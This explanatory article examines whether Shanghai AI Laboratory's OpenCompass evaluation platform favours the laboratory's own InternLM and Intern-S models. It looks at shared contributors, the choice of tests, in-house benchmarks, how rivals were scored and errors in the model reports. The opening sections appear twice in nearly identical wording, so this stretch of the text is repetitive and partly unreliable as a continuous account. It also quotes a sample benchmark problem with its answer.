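# OpenCompass and InternLM: how Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluates its own models

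## The laboratory, its models and its evaluation platform

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute in China that builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and releases them for anyone to download. It has named its language models InternLM since 2023, and since 2025 it has continued the line with the scientific models Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro. The laboratory also develops OpenCompass, a software package and a set of public rankings that measure how well language models answer test questions. Because the laboratory both builds models and ranks them, its own models could benefit. Whether they do is largely an empirical question, and much of the evidence is public.

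### A state laboratory with a commercial partner

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020. According to China Daily's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, the same ceremony included investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, but these covered investment funds and industrial projects, so the total does not indicate the laboratory's budget. On a recruitment site, Shanghai AI Laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute", a Chinese policy term for research bodies with freer rules on funding and hiring than older state institutes.

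The laboratory also has close ties to SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for face recognition. LabIndex's *PJLab*, a directory entry that gives no references, names SenseTime as a founding partner alongside Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Better evidence is that SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, spoke for the laboratory in the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK)'s account of the launch of their joint institute. SenseTime and the laboratory then developed the first InternLM in 2023, in collaboration with CUHK, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. A company that sells its own AI products therefore had a stake in how at least the early InternLM models scored. SenseTime has since placed first in an OpenCompass ranking itself. The later Intern-S reports name only the laboratory on the title page.

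The models so far, with size in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets):

| Model | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM | July 2023; larger version September 2023 | 7 billion; 20 billion |
| InternLM2 | January 2024 | 7 and 20 billion |
| InternLM2.5 | July 2024 | 7 billion at first |
| InternLM3 | January 2025 | 8 billion |
| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | 241 billion |
| Intern-S1-Pro | February 2026 | 1 trillion |
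| Intern-S2-Preview | May 2026; larger version August 2026 | 35 billion; 397 billion |

The models in the table before Intern-S1 were general-purpose language models. The technical report *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model for scientific work that also takes images, molecular structures and measurements over time as input. Its developers took Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on 5 trillion tokens (fragments of words), more than half of them from scientific text. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) presents its successor as the first scientific model of its kind with a trillion parameters. The successor became available on 4 February 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

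The newest model comes in two sizes. The smaller one builds on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to InternLM's model card, *Intern-S2-Preview*. This model's release date of 15 May comes from a repost, BestHub's *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*. The technical report *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) mainly covers the larger model. Bowen Zhou leads the team, and his project page, *Intern-S Series* (2025), treats S1, S1-Pro and S2 as one family.

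### What OpenCompass provides

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. An evaluation toolkit is software that gives the questions to a model, collects its answers and applies the scoring rule. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their results. Different groups often produce these three things. For example, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for secondary school students, and its organisers are not involved in the many toolkits that now use its problems to test language models.

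OpenCompass supplies an evaluation toolkit, question sets and leaderboards. The team's technical paper, *OpenCompass* (2026), describes the toolkit, which can run more than 100 sets of questions, most of them written by other groups. The team publishes its own sets, including LiveMathBench and NeedleBench, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It also offers a copy of the 2025 AIME problems there and lists "convincing leaderboards" among its aims. The leaderboards are on a website called CompassRank. According to OpenCompass's current project description, developers enter by emailing the team a link to their model or to an online interface for it. A companion toolkit, VLMEvalKit, evaluates models that take images, and in September 2026 the team released AgentCompass, for models that carry out tasks with software tools.

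The first problem of the 2025 AIME serves here as an example of how the platform handles a question. The task is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The answer is 70 (the bases are 21 and 49).

A user begins with a configuration file that names the model, the benchmark and the scoring method. The toolkit then places each benchmark problem inside a prompt template, which may also tell the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The OpenCompass team lists "high sensitivity of results to prompt engineering" among the difficulties of the field.

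Next the model writes its answer. A model built for reasoning may produce thousands of words before it reaches the answer, 70. The toolkit saves the full response, and a separate stage strips the formatting, extracts the final value and compares it with the stored answer. This stage can miss a correct solution if the extraction rule requires a boxed number and the model didn't box its answer. If the model reaches its length limit mid-argument, there is no final value to extract. For the first kind of failure, OpenCompass can use a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and decides whether it agrees with the reference. The problem is scored 1 or 0 with or without a judge.

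A benchmark score is the share of answers marked 1, and a leaderboard usually averages the scores from several benchmarks. The OpenCompass paper reprints a table from its academic ranking that covers six tests. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scores 92.79 on following instructions, 37.98 on very hard expert questions, 91.54 on graduate science, 93.44 on AIME 2025, 89.31 on broad knowledge and 82.86 on programming. The mean of these six scores is 81.32, which matches the table's "average" column, so the tests carry equal weight. The 30 AIME problems therefore count as much as the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test.

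Each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points out of 100, so a score of 93.44 cannot come from a single attempt at the exam. It is consistent with 897 correct answers out of 960, or 32 attempts. If the scorer misreads a model's correct answer to one problem every time, the model loses 3.33 points on AIME and 0.56 on the six-test average. In the same table, second place (GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu) and third (OpenAI's GPT-5) are 0.14 apart, so a technical decision about one problem could swap them without anyone intending it.

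### How close the two teams are

The OpenCompass and Intern teams both work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which each paper names directly after its team. InternLM's early pages linked to OpenCompass under the InternLM account on GitHub, where both projects keep their code. By the time of the Intern-S1 report in August 2025, OpenCompass had its own account, while XTuner and LMDeploy, the laboratory's tools for training and running models, remained under InternLM's. Despite the separate accounts, the projects use each other's work. OpenCompass can run models through LMDeploy. The Intern-S1 team took its AIME problems from OpenCompass's collection and used CompassVerifier, a judge model from the OpenCompass team, in both training and testing.

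OpenCompass announced support for Intern-S1's evaluations on 26 July 2025, the month the model was released, and for Intern-S1-Pro's on 5 February 2026, the day after that model was released. The close timing helps outsiders who want to rerun the tests. It also means that the evaluation team must have known about each new model before the public did, or almost as soon.

An older announcement is less neutral in tone. When OpenCompass added InternLM2 in January 2024, it praised the model's "extremely strong performance in these tests" in its news log and invited readers to try it. Four months earlier, it had called Alibaba's Qwen "one of the best-performing open-source models currently available" in the same log. So although the InternLM2 entry reads like advertising for the laboratory's own model, OpenCompass did not reserve its enthusiasm for the laboratory's work.

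The contributor lists give the most direct measure of overlap. The OpenCompass paper lists 30 people. Fifteen of them are also listed as contributors to Intern-S1, assuming "Ge Jiaye" and "Jiaye Ge" are the same person. Twelve are listed for Intern-S1-Pro and 10 for Intern-S2-Preview. Each of these two counts rises by one if the OpenCompass contributor Han Lyu is the Han Lv in the later reports, which is plausible because "Lyu" and "Lv" transcribe the same Chinese surname. Eight names are on all four lists, and 17 of the 30 appear in at least one of the three model reports.

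Some of the matching names may belong to different people, because different Chinese names often look identical in Latin letters. Intern-S1's list has Xiangyu Zhao twice in a row and Intern-S2-Preview's has Yuhong Liu twice, which may be namesakes or mistakes. Kai Chen, Yu Sun, Jun Xu and Lin Zhu are common enough names to make those matches doubtful. Without them, 11 matches with Intern-S1 remain. At least one match has independent support, since Songyang Zhang, who is on both the OpenCompass and Intern-S1 lists, has a GitHub profile (tonysy) that gives Shanghai AI Lab as his workplace and displays both the OpenCompass and InternLM projects. Coincidence is also a much weaker explanation here than it would be across the whole field, because everyone on these lists contributed to projects of a single laboratory.

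Allowing for a few namesakes, the overlap shows that a good part of the OpenCompass team is also credited on the models that OpenCompass scores. It does not show that the people who train the models also grade the competition, because all four lists are alphabetical and none gives roles. Someone may be on the Intern-S1 list for running its benchmarks, as one would expect of evaluation staff, without having worked on its training.

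### Users outside the laboratory

Other developers have used the toolkit almost from the start. According to the OpenCompass news log, the team behind TigerBot, a Chinese language model, adopted it in August 2023, and the team behind Baichuan 2, a direct Chinese rival of InternLM, did so in September. Meta recommends OpenCompass in its introductory guide to the Llama models, according to the current project description. All these reports come from OpenCompass, which has an interest in publicising them.

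Such use gives the laboratory a reason to keep the platform fair. A rival's engineers who run the code on their own model will notice if it mishandles their answers, and because the code is open, they can find the line responsible. If they found a pattern of errors that happened to help InternLM, the platform would lose the users who make it valuable. I would not rely too heavily on this argument, though.

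## The laboratory, its models and its evaluation platform

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute in China that builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and releases them for anyone to download. Its language models have been called InternLM since 2023, and the line has continued since 2025 with scientific models called Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro. The laboratory also develops OpenCompass, a software package and a set of public rankings that measure how well language models answer test questions. It therefore builds models that compete with others and runs one of the rankings that compare them. Whether this benefits its own models is largely an empirical question, and much of the evidence is public.

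### A state laboratory with a commercial partner

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020. According to China Daily's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, officials and companies signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the same ceremony. These deals included investment funds and industrial projects, so their total does not indicate the laboratory's own budget. On a recruitment site, the laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute", a Chinese policy term for research bodies with freer funding and hiring rules than older state institutes.

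The laboratory also has close ties to SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that first became known for face recognition. LabIndex's *PJLab*, a directory entry that gives no references, names SenseTime as a founding partner alongside Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. There is better evidence from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), which launched a joint institute with the laboratory. In CUHK's account of the launch, Professor Tang (Tang Xiao'ou, a founder of SenseTime) spoke for the laboratory. SenseTime then co-developed the first InternLM with the laboratory in 2023, in collaboration with CUHK, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. SenseTime sells its own AI products and later took a first place on an OpenCompass ranking, so it had a stake in how at least the early InternLM models scored. The later Intern-S reports list only the laboratory on the title page.

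The models so far, with size in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets):

| Model | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM | July 2023; larger version September 2023 | 7 billion; 20 billion |
| InternLM2 | January 2024 | 7 and 20 billion |
| InternLM2.5 | July 2024 | 7 billion at first |
| InternLM3 | January 2025 | 8 billion |
| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | 241 billion |
| Intern-S1-Pro | February 2026 | 1 trillion |
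| Intern-S2-Preview | May 2026; larger version August 2026 | 35 billion; 397 billion |

The models before Intern-S1 in the table were general-purpose language models. The technical report *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model designed for scientific work, which accepts images, molecular structures and measurements over time as well as text. Its developers took Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on 5 trillion tokens (fragments of words), about half of them from scientific text. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) presents the successor to Intern-S1 as the first scientific model of its kind with a trillion parameters. That model became available on 4 February 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

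The newest model comes in two sizes. The smaller one builds on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to InternLM's model card, *Intern-S2-Preview*. Its release date of 15 May comes from a repost, BestHub's *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*. The technical report *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) mainly covers the larger one. Bowen Zhou, the team's leader, presents S1, S1-Pro and S2 as one family in *Intern-S Series* (2025).

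### What OpenCompass provides

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. An evaluation toolkit is software that gives the questions to a model, collects its answers and applies the rule. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their results. Different groups often produce these. For example, the organisers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary school students, have no part in the many toolkits that now use its problems to test language models.

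OpenCompass supplies a testing toolkit, sets of questions and leaderboards. The team's technical paper, *OpenCompass* (2026), describes the toolkit, which can run more than 100 sets of questions, most of them made by other groups. The team publishes its own sets, including LiveMathBench and NeedleBench, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its page there also offers a copy of the 2025 AIME problems and lists "convincing leaderboards" among the team's aims. The team publishes its leaderboards on a website called CompassRank. According to the current project description, developers enter a model by emailing the team a link to it or to an online interface for it. A companion toolkit, VLMEvalKit, tests models that take images, and in September 2026 the team released AgentCompass, for models that carry out tasks with software tools.

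The first AIME problem of 2025 can serve as an example of how the evaluation platform handles a question. The task is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The bases are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70.

A user begins with a configuration file that names the model, the benchmark and the scoring method. The toolkit then inserts each problem into a prompt template, which may add instructions, for example to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The OpenCompass team counts "high sensitivity of results to prompt engineering" among the difficulties of the field.

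Next the model writes its answer. A reasoning model may produce thousands of words before it gets to 70. The toolkit saves the full response, and a separate stage strips the formatting, looks for the final value and compares it with the stored answer. This stage can miss a correct solution. If the extraction rule looks for a boxed number and the model didn't box its answer, the rule finds nothing. If the model reaches its length limit mid-argument, there is no final value to find. When the box is missing, OpenCompass can use a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and decides whether it agrees with the reference answer. Both methods score the problem as 1 or 0.

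The score on a benchmark is the share of ones, and a leaderboard usually averages several benchmarks. The OpenCompass paper reprints one such table from its academic ranking, with six tests per model. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scores 92.79 on following instructions, 37.98 on very hard expert questions, 91.54 on graduate science, 93.44 on AIME 2025, 89.31 on broad knowledge and 82.86 on programming. The mean of these six scores is 81.32, which matches the table's "average" column, so the tests carry equal weight. The 30 AIME problems therefore count as much as the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test.

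Because the six tests are weighted equally, a problem on a small test affects the average more than one on a large test. Each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points out of 100, so a score of 93.44 cannot come from a single attempt at the test; it is consistent with 897 correct answers out of 960, or 32 attempts. If the scorer misread a model's correct answer to one problem every time, the model would lose 3.33 points on AIME and 0.56 on the six-test average. In the same table, second place (GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu) and third (OpenAI's GPT-5) are 0.14 apart, so a technical decision about one problem could swap them even if nobody intended it.

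### How close the two teams are

The teams behind OpenCompass and the Intern models both belong to Shanghai AI Laboratory, and their papers name the laboratory directly after the team. InternLM's early pages linked to OpenCompass under the InternLM account on GitHub, where both projects keep their code. By the time of the Intern-S1 report in August 2025, OpenCompass had its own account, while XTuner and LMDeploy, the laboratory's tools for training and running models, remained under InternLM's. The projects still use each other's work. OpenCompass can run models through LMDeploy, and the Intern-S1 team took its AIME problems from OpenCompass's collection and used CompassVerifier, a judge model from the OpenCompass team, to supply rewards in training.

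The two projects also time their releases closely. OpenCompass announced support for Intern-S1's evaluations on 26 July 2025, the month of the model's release, and for Intern-S1-Pro's on 5 February 2026, the day after that model came out. This helps outsiders who want to rerun the tests. It also suggests that the evaluation team was working on the new model before its public release.

An older announcement is less neutral. When OpenCompass added InternLM2 in January 2024, the team credited the model in its news log with "extremely strong performance in these tests" and invited readers to try it. This reads like advertising for the laboratory's own model. But four months earlier the team had also praised a competitor, calling Alibaba's Qwen "one of the best-performing open-source models currently available".

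The contributor lists give the most direct measure of overlap. The OpenCompass paper names 30 people. Fifteen of those names also appear in the Intern-S1 report, assuming "Ge Jiaye" and "Jiaye Ge" are the same person. Twelve appear in the Intern-S1-Pro report and 10 in the Intern-S2-Preview report. The last two counts each rise by one if OpenCompass's Han Lyu is the Han Lv of the later reports, which is plausible because the two spellings can transcribe the same Chinese surname. Eight names are on all four lists, and 17 of the 30 OpenCompass contributors appear in at least one of the three model reports.

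Some of the shared names may belong to different people, because different Chinese names often look identical in Latin letters. Intern-S1's list has Xiangyu Zhao twice in a row and Intern-S2-Preview's has Yuhong Liu twice, which may be namesakes or errors. Kai Chen, Yu Sun, Jun Xu and Lin Zhu are all common enough names to make those matches doubtful. Without these four, 11 matches with Intern-S1 remain. At least one match has independent support. Songyang Zhang is on both the OpenCompass and Intern-S1 lists, and his GitHub profile, under the name tonysy, gives Shanghai AI Lab as his workplace and displays both the OpenCompass and InternLM projects. Coincidence is also much less likely here than it would be across the whole field, because everyone on these lists contributed to projects of a single laboratory.

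The overlap shows that a good part of the OpenCompass team is credited on models that OpenCompass scores, although a few of the matches may be different people with the same name. All four lists are alphabetical and none gives roles, so they do not establish that the people who train the models also grade competing ones. Someone on the Intern-S1 list may only have run its benchmarks, as one would expect of evaluation staff, and never worked on the training.

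### Users outside the laboratory

Other developers have relied on the toolkit almost from the start. According to the OpenCompass news log, the team behind TigerBot, a Chinese language model, adopted it in August 2023, and the team behind Baichuan 2, a Chinese model that competes directly with InternLM, did so in September. Meta also recommends OpenCompass in its introductory guide to the Llama models, according to the current project description. All of these reports come from OpenCompass itself, which has an interest in publicising them.

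When a rival's engineers run the OpenCompass code on their own model, they may well notice if it mishandles the model's answers, and because the code is open, they can find the line responsible. If they found a pattern of errors that happened to help InternLM, the platform would start to lose the users who make it valuable to the laboratory. This check is limited to the software. When a developer emails a link to request a place on the leaderboard, the OpenCompass team runs the evaluation and the developer sees only the result.

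### Conflict of interest

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it gains from one result over another, whether or not it acts on that. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when hearing that company's case, even if the ruling is impeccable. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict therefore doesn't accuse it of misconduct, which would require a further act, such as altering a score or choosing a setting because it hurt a rival.

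By this definition the laboratory has a conflict of interest. Good scores bring its models attention and users, and its own staff write the code that produces the scores. Developers routinely test their own models, but it is less common for a developer to also publish rankings of other developers' models, as the laboratory does.

A conflict of interest can bias results even when everyone is honest. When a team's own model scores surprisingly low, the team looks for a bug and sometimes finds one in the answer extraction. It may not recheck a rival's surprisingly low score. Every correction would then be legitimate, but the results would still favor the team's own model. The laboratory may also take more care than a disinterested evaluator would, because it knows how the arrangement looks.

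Establishing which of these happened requires looking beyond the definition at whether the laboratory's model reports test rival models fairly, whether the scoring method could favor the laboratory's own models, and whether the public rankings and outside testers' results show such a bias.

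## What the InternLM and Intern-S1 reports do with OpenCompass

With each new model, the laboratory publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of rival models. Readers who rely on this table have to trust that the laboratory scored the rivals properly and didn't choose tests to suit its own model.

### The general-purpose models

The InternLM2 technical report (2024) covers 30 benchmarks. On the model cards (the pages that accompany a download) for InternLM2 and InternLM2.5, the team credits OpenCompass for the scores, marks figures taken from the original papers with an asterisk, and warns that scores may change between versions of OpenCompass. The InternLM3 card repeats the warning about versions, but its asterisks mark runs in which the model reasoned at length before answering.

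The InternLM2 team also checked for contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. It compared how well models predicted the text of real test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with how well they predicted imitations written by GPT-4. A model that predicts the real questions much better has probably seen them before. The check is sensible but covers only one benchmark. The Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro reports describe no such check for their scientific tests.

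### What the Intern-S teams take from OpenCompass

Besides the AIME problems and CompassVerifier, the Intern-S1 team took its testing software from OpenCompass. The team used the main toolkit for text and VLMEvalKit for images. OpenCompass publishes instructions and a configuration file for repeating the text tests.

For Intern-S1-Pro, the team added a third toolkit, AgentCompass, but had not released it when the report came out in March 2026, so outsiders could not repeat any test that depended on it until that September. InternLM's card for its newest model, *Intern-S2-Preview-397B*, names the same three toolkits. It gives the model's output limit on text tests, 256,000 tokens, but no limit for rival models. It also lists a score of 44.7 on WildClawBench, which the InternLM team hosts under its own account.

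On its Hugging Face page, InternLM lists OpenCompass beside its own training software and calls it a "fair, open, and reproducible benchmark".

### Intern-S1 against its starting point

*Intern-S1* compares the model with eight others on 17 benchmarks. Intern-S1 comes first on seven of the nine scientific benchmarks but on only one of the eight general ones, MathVista, a test of math problems with pictures. The team chose the final version partly by its scores on the evaluation set, which may have raised its results slightly.

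The most informative rival in the table is Qwen3-235B, because the Intern-S1 team built its model on it. The difference between the two shows roughly what the laboratory's own training added:

| Test | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatBench (properties of materials) | 52.1 | 75.0 | 22.9 |
| SmolInstruct (small molecules) | 28.7 | 51.0 | 22.3 |
| ChemBench (chemistry questions) | 75.8 | 83.4 | 7.6 |
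| GPQA (graduate science) | 71.1 | 77.3 | 6.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 4.5 |
| ProteinLMBench (proteins) | 59.8 | 63.1 | 3.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.0 | 86.7 | 1.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.2 | 83.5 | 1.3 |

The two largest gains by far are on specialised tests of materials and molecules, as one would expect after so much training on scientific text. If the laboratory's software simply favoured its own models, the gains should be more even. The pattern does not show whether the model learned chemistry in general or mainly the kinds of question in these two tests.

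### Intern-S1-Pro's choice of tests

*Intern-S1-Pro* compares the model with four rivals: Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro leads on six of nine scientific tests but on only two of 12 general ones. On AIME 2025, for example, it scores 93.1 and beats only the Qwen model. The team concludes that Intern-S1-Pro is ahead of the leading closed models in scientific reasoning. The team's first example is SciReasoner, a collection of 149 tasks on which Intern-S1-Pro scores 55.5 and the next best model 15.3.

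The choice of tests accounts for part of this lead. Between the two reports, the team dropped three scientific tests and added three. On the dropped tests, Intern-S1 had led by only 0.1 points on ChemBench, come second on a physics test and come fourth on ProteinLMBench. The new tests are SciReasoner, Biology-Instruction and Mol-Instructions, on which Intern-S1-Pro leads by 40.2, 40.5 and 14.2 points. It leads on three of the six tests that stayed.

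Intern-S1-Pro also scores slightly lower than its smaller predecessor, Intern-S1, on four of those six tests: 72.8 against 75.0 on MatBench, 63.3 against 63.9 on MicroVQA, 65.2 against 65.7 on MSEarth-MCQ and 52.8 against 55.0 on XLRS-Bench. The report's passage on improvements over Intern-S1 omits these results. A change of settings may explain some of the drops, because Intern-S1 normally reasoned at length before answering, while Intern-S1-Pro answered directly on three of these four tests.

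The choice of new tests may be innocent, since the team wanted a model that could work with molecules and biological sequences, and developers usually test a model on what they built it to do. Even so, the "six of nine" result depends a good deal on which nine tests the team chose.

### Who made the tests

Some of the tests come from people who also worked on the model. The table compares the author list of each test's paper with the contributor list of Intern-S1-Pro:

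| Test | Subject | Authors also on the Intern-S1-Pro list | Intern-S1-Pro | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | many sciences | 12 of 32 | 55.5 | 15.3 |
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and proteins | 2 of 15 | 52.5 | 12.0 |
| SFE | scientific images | 6 of 29 | 52.7 | 58.9 |
| MSEarth-MCQ | Earth science figures | 4 of 10 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| SmolInstruct | small molecules | none | 74.8 | 58.3 |
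| Mol-Instructions | molecules and proteins | none | 48.8 | 34.6 |
| MatBench | materials | none | 72.8 | 64.9 |
| XLRS-Bench | remote-sensing images | none | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| MicroVQA | microscope images | none | 63.3 | 69.0 |

The shared names probably belong to the same people. Even the two shared names on Biology-Instruction, Yuchen Ren and Dongzhan Zhou, also appear on SciReasoner, and two more of its authors are on the earlier Intern-S1 list. The laboratory's researchers therefore helped create four of the nine scientific tests.

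Intern-S1-Pro leads on two of the four tests that the laboratory's own people helped to make, and on four of the five outside tests. Gemini-3-Pro beats it on the other two in-house tests, SFE by 6.2 points and MSEarth-MCQ by 0.6, which is some evidence that the laboratory did not design these tests to favor its models. But Intern-S1-Pro's two leads on the in-house tests are about 40 points each, while none of its leads on outside tests exceeds 16.5.

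The general tests add a little to this. Intern-S1-Pro leads on two of them, including SArena, which asks for drawings in computer code. Its lead on SArena is 0.9, and seven of that test's 15 authors are on the model's list. The paper behind ScreenSpot V2, a test of finding buttons and icons on a screen, has 11 authors, four of whom are also on the list, but Gemini-3-Pro scores highest on that test.

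A separate comparison makes Intern-S1-Pro look better than it should. It outscores all the other models tested on nine tasks from SciTS, a test that uses measurements taken over time, in one case by 99.5 to 72.5. At least four SciTS authors are also on Intern-S1-Pro's author list. The larger problem is that the other models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, are smaller or older than those in the main table, and none has Intern-S1-Pro's built-in component for reading such measurements.

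### Home advantage or real specialisation

Training data explains the 40-point leads better than authorship does. Biology-Instruction contains both a test and a large set of training examples, and the Intern-S1-Pro team trained its model on those examples after rewriting them in more fluent language. Nothing in the report suggests that GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro was trained on these tasks. Using the examples this way isn't contamination as long as the test questions were kept out of the training set.

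The report contains a fairer comparison, with a specialised model that the Biology-Instruction team had trained on the same data. Over 21 tasks, that model averages 39.24, Intern-S1-Pro 52.45, and Gemini-3-Pro, the best general-purpose rival, 12.0. Intern-S1-Pro leads Gemini-3-Pro by about 40 points, but the specialised model also leads it by about 27. The 13-point gap between Intern-S1-Pro and the specialised model is therefore the better estimate of what the laboratory's larger model and broader training added.

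The 13-point average gain is spread unevenly across the tasks. Intern-S1-Pro beats the specialised model on 17 of the 21, but two tasks account for almost half of the gain: predicting how brightly a protein glows (78.14 against 2.57) and what reaction an enzyme carries out (72.70 against 19.79). The specialised model wins by 63.09 to 34.50 on sorting RNA molecules into families. The team's claim that a large general model can outperform a specialised one holds for most of these tasks, though the margin is typically smaller than the average suggests.

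The results on SciReasoner look similar. The report does not establish whether Intern-S1-Pro trained on matching examples, but it probably did. The four rival models come from four companies and differ widely on other tests, but they all score between 11.9 and 15.3 on SciReasoner. On SFE, which also covers several sciences, the same four score between 41.4 and 58.9. Something about SciReasoner seems to lower all their scores, perhaps unfamiliar notation or answer formats. Giving each rival a few worked examples of every task before the test would be one way to check.

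Intern-S1-Pro also had its reasoning mode switched off on five of the six scientific benchmarks where it leads, including SciReasoner. A model that answers such questions well without working through them has most likely learned the tasks directly from examples.

SmolInstruct and Mol-Instructions, both made outside the laboratory, also supply training examples, and researchers normally train a model on MatBench's tasks before testing it. Intern-S1-Pro's leads on tests like these are evidence that it is specialised, and a chemist who needs such predictions has good reason to try it. The leads are much weaker evidence that it reasons about science better than Gemini-3-Pro, which beats it on all three tests with questions about scientific figures and microscope images.

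The later report *Intern-S2-Preview* gives the larger S2 model an average of 56.92 on the biology test. A separate add-on, which stores knowledge of one field and leaves the main model unchanged, raises this average to 60.32.

### Are the rivals' scores too low?

A developer could also make its model look good by testing rivals carelessly, for example with a length limit that cuts off their answers. The results table in *OpenCompass*, from June 2026, allows a partial check because it includes five of the rivals from the Intern-S1 report on four of the same tests. In each cell below, the first figure is from the Intern-S1 report and the second is from the OpenCompass table.

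| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 / 85.85 | 83.8 / 84.72 | 83.0 / 88.65 | 91.5 / 90.02 |
| OpenAI o3 | 85.0 / 83.02 | 83.3 / 82.32 | 88.9 / 85.10 | 92.2 / 92.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.4 / 83.52 | 80.6 / 80.56 | 87.5 / 88.96 | 79.7 / 80.04 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.2 / 80.89 | 71.1 / 73.23 | 81.5 / 82.40 | 85.0 / 85.77 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 82.7 / 78.39 | 77.8 / 72.73 | 51.4 / 49.06 | 90.2 / 88.54 |

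Eleven of the 20 figures are higher in the model report and nine are lower. The rivals' scores average about half a point higher there, mostly because of Kimi-K2-Instruct, which scores higher on all four tests.

The difference that most disadvantages a rival is in Gemini 2.5 Pro's AIME score, which is 83.0 in the report and 88.65 in the later figures. Intern-S1 scored 86.0, so the later figure puts Gemini ahead of it. On the same test, o3 is above Intern-S1 with the report's figure and below it with the later one. Using all the later figures in the Intern-S1 table would move a rival above Intern-S1 in two places, one of them by 0.02 points, and below it in three.

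The scores for rival models are even more favorable in the Intern-S1-Pro report. Of the six that can be compared with the OpenCompass table, five are higher in the report, and Gemini-3-Pro's MMLU-Pro score is the same in both. Kimi-K2.5, for example, has 96.1 on AIME in the report against 91.88 in the table, and 85.0 against 80.57 on the programming test LiveCodeBench.

These 26 comparisons provide no evidence that the laboratory understates its rivals' scores. However, both sets of figures come from the same laboratory, so an error in the shared software could affect both. The comparisons also cover only general tests, where the Intern models rarely lead, while the claims of superiority rest on scientific tests that the OpenCompass table leaves out. The table also omits the Intern models, so it cannot show whether the laboratory scores its own models too high.

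### Where the rivals' figures come from

According to the model cards for Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro, the team used OpenCompass and VLMEvalKit "to evaluate all models". The Intern-S1-Pro report, however, mentions the toolkits only in connection with Intern-S1-Pro.

There are reasons to doubt that the laboratory measured every figure itself. If both of Kimi-K2.5's AIME scores were averages over 32 attempts, chance would explain a difference of about one point, not four. The team must have used different settings from the leaderboard's or taken the figure from elsewhere. InternLM's project page also has a table for Intern-S1-mini, a smaller version of Intern-S1. Most of the model's own scores there have two decimal places, but nearly all of those for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B have one or none. That would be odd if one program had produced both columns, although someone may have rounded by hand.

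The most likely explanation is that some figures come from the rival developers' own announcements, as they openly did in the InternLM2 tables, but the evidence does not settle this. Copied figures would not usually hurt the rivals, because developers tend to publish results from settings that suit their models. But they would make the statement on the cards wrong, and the tables would be mixing scores from different test conditions without marking which are which.

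### Errors in the Intern-S1-mini results

The August 2025 version of the Intern-S1 report gives Intern-S1-mini 63.1 on ProteinLMBench, exactly the same score as the larger Intern-S1. InternLM's model card, *Intern-S1-mini*, gives 58.47. The higher score moves Intern-S1-mini from third to first among four models, ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL (59.8) and Qwen3-8B (59.1).

The card's ProteinLMBench score is almost certainly right. The report credits Intern-S1-mini with the best open-source score on 11 of 17 benchmarks. Its tables give that total only if the model does not lead on ProteinLMBench, and a score of 63.1 would put it in the lead. The count was evidently based on the correct score, and the wrong one was then copied into the table.

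The Intern-S1 report has a similar mistake with MatBench. The text reports a score of 75.0 for Intern-S1-mini, which is the larger model's score, and a lead of 20.7 points. The table lists Intern-S1-mini at 61.6, which makes the lead 7.3 points. On the physics test, the text reports a lead of 4.9 points, but the table shows 0.5.

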